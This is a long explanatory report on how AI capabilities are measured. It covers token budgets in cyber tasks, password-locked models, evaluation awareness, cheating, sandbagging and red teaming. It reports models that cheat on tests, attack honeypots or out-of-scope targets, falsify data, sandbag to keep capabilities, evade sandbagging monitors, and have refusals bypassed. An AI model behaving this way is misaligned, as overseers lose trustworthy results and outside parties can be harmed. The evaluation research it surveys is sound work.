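AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports a change in models released in November 2025. AISI and Irregular found that these models could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as cyber tests typically allowed. For about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. At the higher limit, an average attempt cost about \$10 and the most expensive cost less than \$60. Many attackers could therefore easily afford more tokens than an ordinary test would allow.

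Success rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5 per cent of the time with 2 million tokens and 30 per cent with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the trend continued, the next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. Testers see no obvious point at which more tokens stop helping.

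A low token limit hides more success on long tasks than on short ones. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, models need thousands of tokens for a task that takes a skilled person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, the simulated company network, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

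Time horizons depend heavily on the token limit. AISI calculates them at an 80 per cent success rate, which is stricter than METR's 50 per cent. For the best models, the horizon on AISI's narrower cyber tasks was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Newer models also gain more from extra tokens, so progress looks faster at the higher limit. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the horizon's doubling time as 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens and 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million.

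Outside cybersecurity, the effect varies. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for six models on five benchmarks, using far larger compute budgets than the benchmarks' designers had in mind. The table compares each result with the one at the highest budget in common use.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
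|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two software benchmarks gained little partly because evaluators already run them with large budgets. HealthBench's usual budget is tiny, but every model still levelled off within it. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running a program. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. On AISI's cyber tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens, so even those scores are lower bounds.

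A model's score also depends on the rules for submitting answers. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers to a task and counted it as solved if any of them was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra submissions added 9 percentage points when the models got no feedback and 25 when they learned whether each answer was correct. A hacker usually finds out quickly whether an exploit has worked, so the 25-point gain is probably the better guide to cyberattacks. It would be a poor guide to how well a model can advise someone on growing a virus, because feedback there is slow.

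Defenders may benefit less than attackers from a larger budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking tasks, rose with spending, but that extra spending brought no meaningful improvement on a benchmark of defensive work. This compares only one benchmark of each kind, though, and a different scaffold might have used the money better.

Further training can raise a model's score even when the number of attempts stays the same. In *Cyber-Zero* (2025), a model with 14 billion parameters solved 2.0 per cent of the tasks in a hacking-competition benchmark on its first attempt. A version with extra training on machine-written examples of such work solved 7.7 per cent. The original model still scored lower when both had five attempts. These scores don't show whether the training brought out a skill the model already had or gave it a new one.

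### Models with a password

Elicitation is hard to study because testers who fail to bring out an ability usually don't know that it is there. In one of the few known natural cases, some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) deliberately hid abilities in models so that they could test elicitation methods on abilities they knew were there.

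Researchers trained a capable model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. On coding problems, a 7-billion-parameter model learned to write programs as poor as those of a 1-billion-parameter model. They did the same for mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining faults in code. Then they tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

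On tasks with long answers, training a model many times on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of its hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, possibly because a one-letter answer carries little information and is easy to memorise. After training on one area of mathematics, a model usually recovered its ability in the others too, even if each area had a different password.

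The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than the quantity. When the demonstrations came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama-7B but often remained far below their own hidden level, however many demonstrations were used. Testers could face the same problem with a model that surpasses every human expert at a dangerous task, since nobody could demonstrate its full ability.

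Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and in explaining faults. It did worse in mathematics, because the locked model was imitating a model so weak that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward. It didn't work at all on a model that had learned to produce random tokens.

An ability that is hidden naturally may be harder to recover than one locked behind a password, because whether the model shows it may depend on its situation in complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues had also trained the models to do these tasks well, which probably made the hidden ability easier to recover. In a toy experiment, small models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it later. The experiments also covered only abilities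 that some prompt could have brought out, not those that need new tools or long further training.

Later results are mixed. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) used passwords to create larger models that simulate deliberate underperformance. Training on one correct demonstration was again enough to recover each model's hidden ability on the same task. But one model hid its ability only on a set of hacking problems, and training it on other tasks didn't recover it. To find an ability hidden this way, testers have to suspect it already and be able to demonstrate it.

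Different methods worked best on different models in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). On two password-locked versions of Mistral, an open model, a common form of fine-tuning brought average accuracy to 39 and 21 per cent, while five solved examples in the prompt brought it to 58 and 51. In another version, researchers had suppressed the ability by disrupting the model's internal activity. Fine-tuning raised that version's accuracy to 55 per cent, and the five examples raised it to only 27. A tester who used only one method would have badly underestimated at least one of these models.

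Testers can also change a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that one such method did as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models. On models that other researchers had locked, the method recovered 99 per cent of the hidden performance in one case but only 44 per cent in another. The researchers could calculate these percentages because they had the password. A naturally hidden ability has no password, so a tester who recovers 44 per cent of it cannot know that more than half is still missing.

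### Revealing an ability or teaching it

Testers who try very hard to bring out an ability may instead teach it to the model and then record it as one the model already had. Greenblatt and colleagues give translation as an example. Prompting a model to act as a professional translator can reveal that it knows French, but including a French dictionary in the prompt supplies part of that knowledge.

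Taylor and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained models on single demonstrations. A model with no hidden ability improved by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions. Most models reached nearly 100 per cent on noughts and crosses because their opponent always played the same way, so they could copy the winning moves. The model that hid its hacking ability improved by about 35 points on the hacking problems, although the password raised its score by only 13. For each model, the testers also kept the stage of training that scored highest on the test, which tends to exaggerate the gain.

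Whether a dangerous skill is already in the model or has to come from the training data affects who could use it. Someone with a few examples and little money may be able to bring out a skill the model already has, but an attacker who has to teach the model the skill needs data that contain it. Suppose a model does well on a virology test after training on hundreds of correct answers written by expert virologists. An attacker who couldn't have written those answers may be unable to repeat the result, so the score could overstate the danger from amateurs, though it might still be a fair estimate of what a state laboratory could do.

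Scores from before the training don't settle which has happened, since a hidden ability and a missing one can look identical. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs from its training data. Before the model trains on each example, the tester records how badly it predicts the answer. This loss, $\ell_i$, is measured in bits. It is zero if the model is certain of the right answer and 2 if it is guessing evenly among four options. Let $L$ be the trained model's average loss on new questions of the same kind. The excess description length over $n$ examples is

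$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

Suppose a model starts training by guessing among four options, a loss of 2 bits, and ends with a loss of 0.2 bits. If its loss drops to that level after five examples, it has absorbed about 9 bits. That is far too little to contain a subject like virology, so the model probably had the knowledge already. If the loss falls steadily over 5,000 examples, it has absorbed about 4,500 bits, and the training may well have taught it something.

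Donoway and colleagues support the measure with proofs and toy models. They warn that a model can also improve quickly at first just by learning the answer format. The training method isn't a reliable sign either. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that very good demonstrations may teach a model behaviour it could not have produced by itself, while reinforcement learning may only make existing behaviour more common.

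### How hard testers should try

Testers can always try another prompt, improve the scaffold or pay for more tokens, so they need some reason to stop. Shah and colleagues say that testers should look for the score a model would probably reach with about as much prompting, fine-tuning and computing power as a motivated bad actor would use. They don't have to find the model's absolute limit.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no clear boundary" to how much elicitation testers should do, because there is always another way to improve the score. Testers could put in more effort than any likely attacker, but Shah and colleagues think this is probably too conservative and would take time better spent on safety. They leave open the question of how much elicitation is right.

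The standard also depends on knowing who the attackers are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines a developer's promise to match its elicitation to the resources of the actors in its threat models. The review credits the developer for making that connection but calls for more detail on those resources and on how much computing goes into fine-tuning. Without that detail, outsiders can't tell whether the tests would cover a lone criminal or an intelligence agency.

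Matching a single attacker's budget may be too low a standard for testers, because attackers can share their methods. Testers may find it harder to share theirs. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that methods for bringing out more dangerous abilities could be too sensitive to share. One institute might therefore report a low score that another already knows how to raise.

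Irregular has proposed a more precise guide, at least for computing budgets. Testers calculate the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose attempts cost \$1 each and one in 100 succeeds, so each success costs \$100. If raising the budget to \$10 per attempt produces 30 successes in 100, the cost per success falls to about \$33. If raising it to \$40 produces 35, the cost per success rises to about \$114, because most of the extra money goes on attempts that have already gone wrong.

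Testers who stop at the lowest point get good value for money, but they don't find the model's limit. An attacker who wants to break into one particular bank would willingly pay \$114. AISI is working on a different rule, under which testers keep raising the budget until the model stops solving harder tasks. Even that could show only the model's limit with the current scaffold and tools.

### Old results and new tools

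A test result can become out of date even if the model's weights don't change. Suppose testers find in January that a model can't complete a long cyberattack, and in June a programmer publishes a scaffold that keeps better notes. The same model might now succeed. Shah and colleagues call this kind of discovery potentially destabilising when it works through a model's public interface, because many users would suddenly gain an ability that no safety test had covered.

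Attackers can get more out of a model without new techniques if computing gets cheaper. When the price of a token halves, an attacker can buy twice as many for the same money, which in AISI's example would add about five percentage points to the success rate. An attack that only a government could afford when testers examined the model might be within a criminal's budget a few years later.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers leave a safety buffer by adding protections before a model reaches the level they consider dangerous. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded as little as 10 per cent of the time, and treated a threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. It is unclear how large the buffer should be, because nobody has established how much all possible improvements could add in total. It may need to be large, since a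 bigger token budget alone raised AISI's estimate from two hours to 14.

Developers can repeat their tests when people find better ways to bring out a model's capabilities. If they run the model on their own computers, they can also watch how people use it and restrict access when a new method makes it more dangerous. They lose that control once they publish the weights, so testers of an open model have to allow for every method that people might invent while anyone still has a copy.

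## What happens when a model recognises the test, cheats or holds back?

A test result can be misleading because testers ask the wrong questions, run out of hard tasks or give a model too little time. The model's own behaviour can also make a result misleading. The model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may cheat by exploiting flaws in the test or breaking its rules. It may also sandbag, which means deliberately performing below its ability.

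Cheating makes a score too high if nobody notices it. If testers notice and mark the attempt as a failure, the score may be too low, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, also makes a score too low, so it undermines any claim that the model is below a capability threshold.

Evaluation awareness can raise a model's score, lower it or leave it unchanged. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) explain in *EvalDetectBench* that the effect depends on what the model does next. In a test of ability, it might deliberately underperform (sandbag) or cheat. In a test of behaviour, it might behave well because testers are watching, which makes it look safer than it is. It might also behave badly because it has concluded that nothing in the simulation is real, which makes it look more dangerous than it is.

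### Three time horizons from the same attempts

On 26 June 2026, METR published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. On METR's suite of software tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

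METR normally marks cheating as failure. This time it also calculated the model's time horizon under two other rules.

| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | More than 270 hours | None published |

The lowest estimate is close to METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6. The highest is nearly seven weeks of full-time work, according to Transformer's news article *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The top of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work.

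As a simplified example, suppose a model tries 20 tasks that would each take a person eight hours. It solves eight honestly, fails four honestly and cheats on the other eight. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if testers discard those attempts and 80 per cent if the cheating counts as success. On the curve $P = h/(h+t)$ from the earlier eight-hour example, the same attempts therefore give a time horizon of about 5, 16 or 32 hours.

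Each rule for scoring cheated attempts depends on a guess about what would have happened without the cheating. Scoring a cheated attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, and scoring it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding cheated attempts is likely to leave a sample of easier tasks, because a model probably cheats most on tasks it finds hard. In METR's case, discarding them also left no data for several informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide.

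METR didn't regard any of the three figures as "a robust measurement" of the model's capabilities, because the figures depended too heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The highest was also far outside the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

METR still had to judge whether GPT-5.6 Sol was dangerous. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Based on this evidence, METR believed the model was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. It therefore didn't expect the model to fully automate AI research or to meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement.

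This conclusion is plausible but weaker than a measured upper bound. A trend gives little warning of a model that departs from it, and a model that cheated on METR's tasks might have cheated on other benchmarks too. OpenAI supplied much of the evidence, and its communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post before publication. METR reports that this review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

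### What a cheating rate can show

A model that cheats has failed the task but may have demonstrated another skill. Accessing a hidden answer inside a test environment is somewhat like breaking into a computer system, so a tester who records only a failure discards some evidence about the model's cyber ability. Cheating can also do harm outside the test, as it did when OpenAI's models left a test environment in an incident the company disclosed in July 2026.

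Cheating rates vary between tests. METR thinks that the prompts in its scaffold and the wording of its tasks can affect them. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate on METR's tasks. In AISI's cyber tests, however, it attempted to cheat in 12 per cent of samples, compared with 15 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.5, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). OpenAI suggests that the behaviour METR saw came from training the model to follow instructions and persist with a task, which can lead it to keep going after it runs out of legitimate options.

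OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test the company later built for this tendency. OpenAI took some of the hardest tasks in a hacking benchmark and added a honeypot, a tempting target that the model was not supposed to attack. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the honeypot 55.4 per cent of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved 1.3 per cent of the tasks honestly.

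That could mean that Astra is more honest, or that it is better at recognising a trap. The models' written reasoning somewhat supports the first explanation, since GPT-5.6 Sol was the model that discussed how the honeypot had been set up. But OpenAI cautions that a rate of zero in this test doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because it thought that if OpenAI could detect and report this behaviour, it would probably also detect more worrying tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. METR would be more concerned about a future model that misbehaved much less, because it might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer was less reassured, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol rarely mentioned that it might be in a test.

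### Asking a model whether it is in a test

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) was the first systematic study of this ability. According to Li and colleagues, nine leading models had to distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources.

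Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC, the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen test a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The highest AUROC in the study was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts in which a model worked as an agent.

Li and colleagues brought the method up to date with 12 models and 746 transcripts, including tests from recent system cards. Each model answered up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether its main purpose was to get something useful done or to evaluate the model. If $v_k$ is 1 when the answer to question $k$ points to a test and 0 when it doesn't, the transcript's score is

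$$P(\text{eval}) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k$$

where $K$ is the number of questions. Four answers out of five that point to a test give a score of 0.8. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, each company's newest did best.

Whether a model appears to recognise a test depends a good deal on the question it is asked. GPT-5.4 almost never identified certain software and office tasks as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motivation behind them, but it nearly always did when they asked where the tasks came from. A set of questions that works well for one model can also underestimate another's awareness by up to 0.08 AUROC.

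The models were also responding partly to writing style. Every model in the comparison rated transcripts from Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11 per cent of the variation in scores on real conversations, when it should have accounted for none. Researchers could therefore mistake an ability to recognise another model's style for an ability to recognise a test.

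A model with an AUROC of 0.89 still makes many errors. It might, for example, correctly identify roughly 80 per cent of tests but wrongly flag roughly 20 per cent of real conversations as tests. If it held back whenever it suspected a test, it would also hold back in about a fifth of its real conversations, and its users might well notice.

Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound on how often a model would recognise a test without being asked. A model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But this assumes the model answers honestly, and nobody has yet tested that assumption.

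### When a model stops mentioning the test

Testers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it answers and count how often it mentions a test. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Li and colleagues reported that the rate at which it expressed this awareness rose from 20 to 80 per cent during its training.

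Apollo Research tests models for deception and sabotage. In 2026, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned that it might be in a test of its alignment in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a checkpoint (a saved version) of GPT-5.5. The table compares these figures with others from OpenAI's two system cards. A dash means the cards contain no comparable figure.

| Tester and setting | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
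|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research, published July 2026 | 43% | 16% | – |
| Apollo Research, published September 2026, with very high reasoning effort | 27.7% | – | 41.1% |
| AISI, two tests of sabotage | – | 3.2% and 9% | – |
| OpenAI, simulated coding work | – | 2.8% | 9.6% |

Only figures in the same row are comparable. Apollo's two rates for GPT-5.5 differ by 15 percentage points because they come from different runs. Rates also vary with the amount of reasoning. Astra's rose from 41.1 to 50.6 per cent at maximum effort, perhaps because a model that writes more has more chances to mention a test.

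The fall from 43 to 16 per cent doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol recognised fewer tests. If a model mentions a test only when it has recognised one, then

$$P(\text{mentions}) = P(\text{recognises}) \times P(\text{mentions} \mid \text{recognises})$$

Suppose both models recognised half of the tests, but GPT-5.5 mentioned 86 per cent of those it recognised and GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned 32 per cent. They would then mention 43 and 16 per cent of all the tests, and the fall might reflect only a change in what the model writes down. OpenAI likewise cautions that Apollo's result could mean either that the model is less aware of tests or that its awareness is less visible.

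Researchers can look for unspoken awareness of being tested inside models whose weights are public. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared the internal activity of six such models when a prompt described the other party as a real user and when it described an AI evaluator. The comparison gave them a direction in each model's activity that they could use to score new prompts.

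In every model, the internal score separated benchmark questions from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But when each model answered 1,000 questions from an honesty benchmark three times, at least 93.9 per cent of its responses contained no sign of awareness of being tested. The internal score also only weakly predicted which responses would contain such a sign, with correlations below 0.19.

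When Heidari and colleagues pushed the activity of several models towards the "evaluator" side, those models mentioned tests more often, so the internal signal can affect what a model writes. But these are fairly small open models, and the internal score might partly reflect the many other differences between benchmark questions and casual conversations.

Testers may also have less reasoning to read from leading models. Astra's written reasoning was shorter than GPT-5.6 Sol's, and more often empty or nearly empty. OpenAI warns that "metagaming", its word for reasoning about how testers will grade or monitor a model, may not stay visible as training continues.

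### Does awareness change behaviour?

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) examined how telling models that they are being tested affects their behaviour, using a task on which Anthropic's models sometimes cheat. Telling Claude Fable 5.2 in the prompt that the task was part of a benchmark cut its cheating rate from 34 to 7 per cent. The older Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, falling from 57 to 53 per cent.

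The experiment took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If the effect is real, a tester who used an obvious benchmark would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating on this task by a factor of about five. Testers could have trusted the older model's result more, even though that model cheated more often.

Anthropic looks for such effects with tools that read a model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's results for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of audit transcripts, the tools linked awareness of a test to a specific choice the model made, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. (Apollo's 43 per cent for GPT-5.5 is instead the share of samples in which the model mentioned a test.) As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether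 those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 simulated coding tasks and found 53 per cent fewer instances of seriously misaligned behaviour in Astra. When it excluded every task on which either model had shown signs of test awareness in its reasoning, the difference was about 57 per cent. Awareness that appeared in the models' reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's better record, though awareness that didn't appear there still might.

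A model can also be wrong about what a test is for. In one of Apollo's sandbagging tests, GPT-5.6 Sol completely misunderstood the purpose in about 70 per cent of samples. A model that tries to give testers what they want may therefore change the wrong behaviour, which makes the bias even harder to correct.

Mistaking a real system for a simulated one could be more serious than the reverse. AISI gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Astra attacked targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly.

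Astra often reasoned about whether its environment was simulated, and sometimes it correctly identified flaws in the simulation. If Astra attacks only when it has correctly identified a simulation, AISI's result overstates the danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated and then acted outside their instructions.

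Even a test with thousands of runs, which would normally measure a failure rate quite precisely, can be hard to interpret when the model often recognises that it is being tested. In Apollo's simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment, because the model so often recognised the tests and Apollo had only three days for its evaluation.

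In February 2026, Apollo Research declined to give any formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Scheming research*, a list of its evaluations. Heidari and colleagues describe what is probably the same case, in which the evaluator declined because the model mentioned being in a test so often that the results would have been unreliable.

### Sandbagging with and without instructions

Van der Weij and colleagues showed in *AI Sandbagging* (2024) that models can sandbag, or deliberately underperform, when instructed or trained to. The experiments with password-locked models relied on the same ability. In 2026, OpenAI prompted Astra to underperform in evaluations, and the model did so in ways that evaded monitors designed to catch sandbagging. These results show that models can sandbag, but not whether they would do so without such prompting or training.

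Most evidence that models sandbag without being told to comes from tests that give them a reason to. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, GPT-5 sometimes underperformed to avoid losing capabilities that would help it achieve a long-term goal. Nobody had told it to underperform, but the goals in its instructions strongly affected how deceptively it behaved.

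Apollo found similar behaviour in other models from 2025. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini sandbagged when doing so furthered their goals, and an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 also underperformed strategically. Some newer models have sandbagged less. Apollo reported low rates of sandbagging for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and when it gave GPT-5.6 Sol an incentive to answer questions incorrectly, the model's accuracy didn't drop.

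It is hard to estimate from these results how often a model would sandbag on an ordinary test of virology or hacking. The rate could be lower than in Apollo's tests, because ordinary tests don't give the model a motive to underperform. It could also be higher than anyone has observed, because successful sandbagging would go unnoticed.

### Can testers catch it?

METR used AI to review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review caught many cases of cheating and helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be sandbagging. OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the reasoning and the test scores weren't misleading.

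This method works only if the model's reasoning reveals what it is doing. OpenAI had told Astra to sandbag when it evaded the monitors, so they might do better against a model that wasn't trying to evade them. But leading models can also do more than earlier ones without writing down any reasoning. AISI estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol could solve maths problems this way that would take a person 3.6 minutes, compared with 2.3 minutes for GPT-5.5. AISI's results suggest that Astra's figure may be about ten times higher than earlier models'. A model might not need to write down much reasoning to choose a wrong answer on purpose.

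Without access to a model's reasoning, testers have only its answers and actions, which OpenAI acknowledges can't conclusively distinguish deliberate failure from a lack of ability. Testers can look for suspicious patterns, such as failing questions rated easy under item response theory while answering harder ones correctly. They can also compare a model's scores with and without an incentive to fail, as Apollo did. A lower score with the incentive would be strong evidence of sandbagging, but a model that held back in both conditions would show no drop.

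Fine-tuning can sometimes recover an ability that a model is hiding, as it did with password-locked models, but a higher score afterwards doesn't prove that the model was sandbagging. Testers also don't know what share of natural sandbagging any of these methods would catch, because in most known cases researchers instructed or trained the model to hide its abilities.

Sandbagging can explain a low score but not a high one. The Astra models solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, so they can't have been hiding the skills it required. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on it, and sandbagging could in principle be the reason. That seems unlikely, because Apollo's incentive test found no drop in GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy, and the model's known fault is trying too hard to pass.

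## How does red teaming find what a fixed test misses?

Benchmark designers have to write all their questions beforehand, but red teamers choose each question after seeing the model's last answer, so they can follow up on anything that looks promising.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can translate into the language of a small island. A benchmark gives the model 50 sentences, the model gets them all wrong, and the tester concludes that it can't do the task. A red teamer starts with the same request and gets the same poor result, but then asks what the model knows about the language. The model mentions that the islanders call it by another name. The red teamer repeats the original request with that name, and this time the translation is good. The tester could not have planned that last request for the benchmark, because the name came from the model's earlier answer.

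Red teaming can also reveal that a model's safeguards are much weaker than they look. *Security Stress Test*, by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro blocked every harmful request that testers made directly, so a benchmark of direct requests would have given it a perfect safety score. When the testers tried to get round its refusals, they succeeded 98 to 100 per cent of the time in every subject, and the model remained nearly as capable as usual in biology, chemistry and coding.

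### From a threat to a new test question

A red team starts an exercise by choosing a threat. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's red team does this. The team picks a harm that could plausibly happen and works backwards through the ways someone might cause it. They consider what the system can do and where people will use it, since a model that summarises patient records can do more damage than the same model helping with short stories. They also decide whom to imitate, such as a criminal or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident.

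Microsoft's team saves time by not testing small models for some dangers. For example, a model with only rudimentary knowledge of weapons may not need a weapons assessment. This is sensible for a weak model, but the team must first know roughly what the model can do, which is harder with a new and more capable one.

The organisers then recruit people who can recognise a dangerous answer. For a biological threat, that probably means a biologist who can tell a workable protocol from one that only looks plausible. The testers base each question on the model's earlier answers. They might ask about the missing part of a partly correct answer, or, if the model refuses, check whether it can answer any questions on the subject. They record each step so that others can reproduce anything they find.

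Next, somebody has to confirm the finding. A model's answers can vary, so a tester would normally repeat the probe, and an expert may need to check the content. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports 916 attempts to make Anthropic's models reveal personal information. Some of the addresses the models supplied looked like leaks but seemed to be made up.

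People who read the same conversation may disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had reviewers rate 1,000 attempted attacks on a five-point scale. Agreement was 0.32 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, and it rose to 0.49 when they reduced the scale to success or failure. Much of the disagreement was about what counts as harmful. Testers can settle some questions about dangerous abilities more objectively, for instance by running an exploit to see whether it works.

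Finally, the developer tries to fix the problem. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the teams that build the products are responsible for reducing them. The finding can also become a new test question. Amazon continuously adds examples from past red teaming to its internal benchmarks, partly to check that later versions of a model don't repeat old mistakes. In the island example, the tester would add a question that uses the islanders' name for their language. The developer would then test every later model on that question with almost no extra work, but a benchmark built this way still covers only problems that somebody has already found.

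### The experiments of 2022

Researchers were paying people to provoke chatbots before 2022, but on a smaller scale. One public dataset had about 5,000 conversations. In 2022, Ganguli and colleagues asked 324 American crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly and collected 38,961 attempts.

The crowdworkers chose their own topics and usually talked to the assistant for up to four turns. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one, which gave them twice as many chances to catch a bad reply. Their choices also provided training data for a second model that scored how harmful a reply was. At the end of each conversation they rated their own success from 0 to 4. They didn't know which model they were talking to.

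Ganguli and colleagues compared models of three sizes, each in four versions. The first was a plain language model with minimal instructions. The second had a prompt with 14 example conversations that showed it how to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third generated 16 replies and offered only the two that a separate scoring model scored as least harmful. Anthropic had trained the fourth by reinforcement learning to produce replies to which the same scoring model gave high scores.

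In an earlier test with a fixed set of standard prompts, Anthropic had found that giving models the 14 example conversations made them much less toxic. But when crowdworkers attacked the models, those given the examples did no better than the plain ones. Ganguli and colleagues suggest that the standard prompts were less adversarial than real people. A developer who relied on the earlier test could have released a safeguard that did very little against a determined user.

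The version trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as the models grew larger, but the other three did not. The version that chose among 16 replies was the hardest to attack overall, partly because it tended to give evasive answers. A red team's failure to get a harmful answer can therefore mean the model has become less useful.

The collection had large gaps despite its size. The models had learned some programming, but Ganguli and colleagues found no attempts to make them write harmful code. Anthropic's staff also found successful kinds of attack that none of the crowdworkers had tried. About 50 people had made roughly 80 per cent of the attempts. Anthropic paid most of them by the task, so some reused one template with a few words changed. The number of attempts therefore exaggerates how much they covered, as it does with repetitive benchmark prompts.

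In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind used a language model instead of people to write test questions. A chatbot with 280 billion parameters answered them, and a smaller model flagged offensive replies. Given only a short prompt asking for a list of questions, the first model wrote 500,000 valid ones. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 18,444 of them, or 3.7 per cent.

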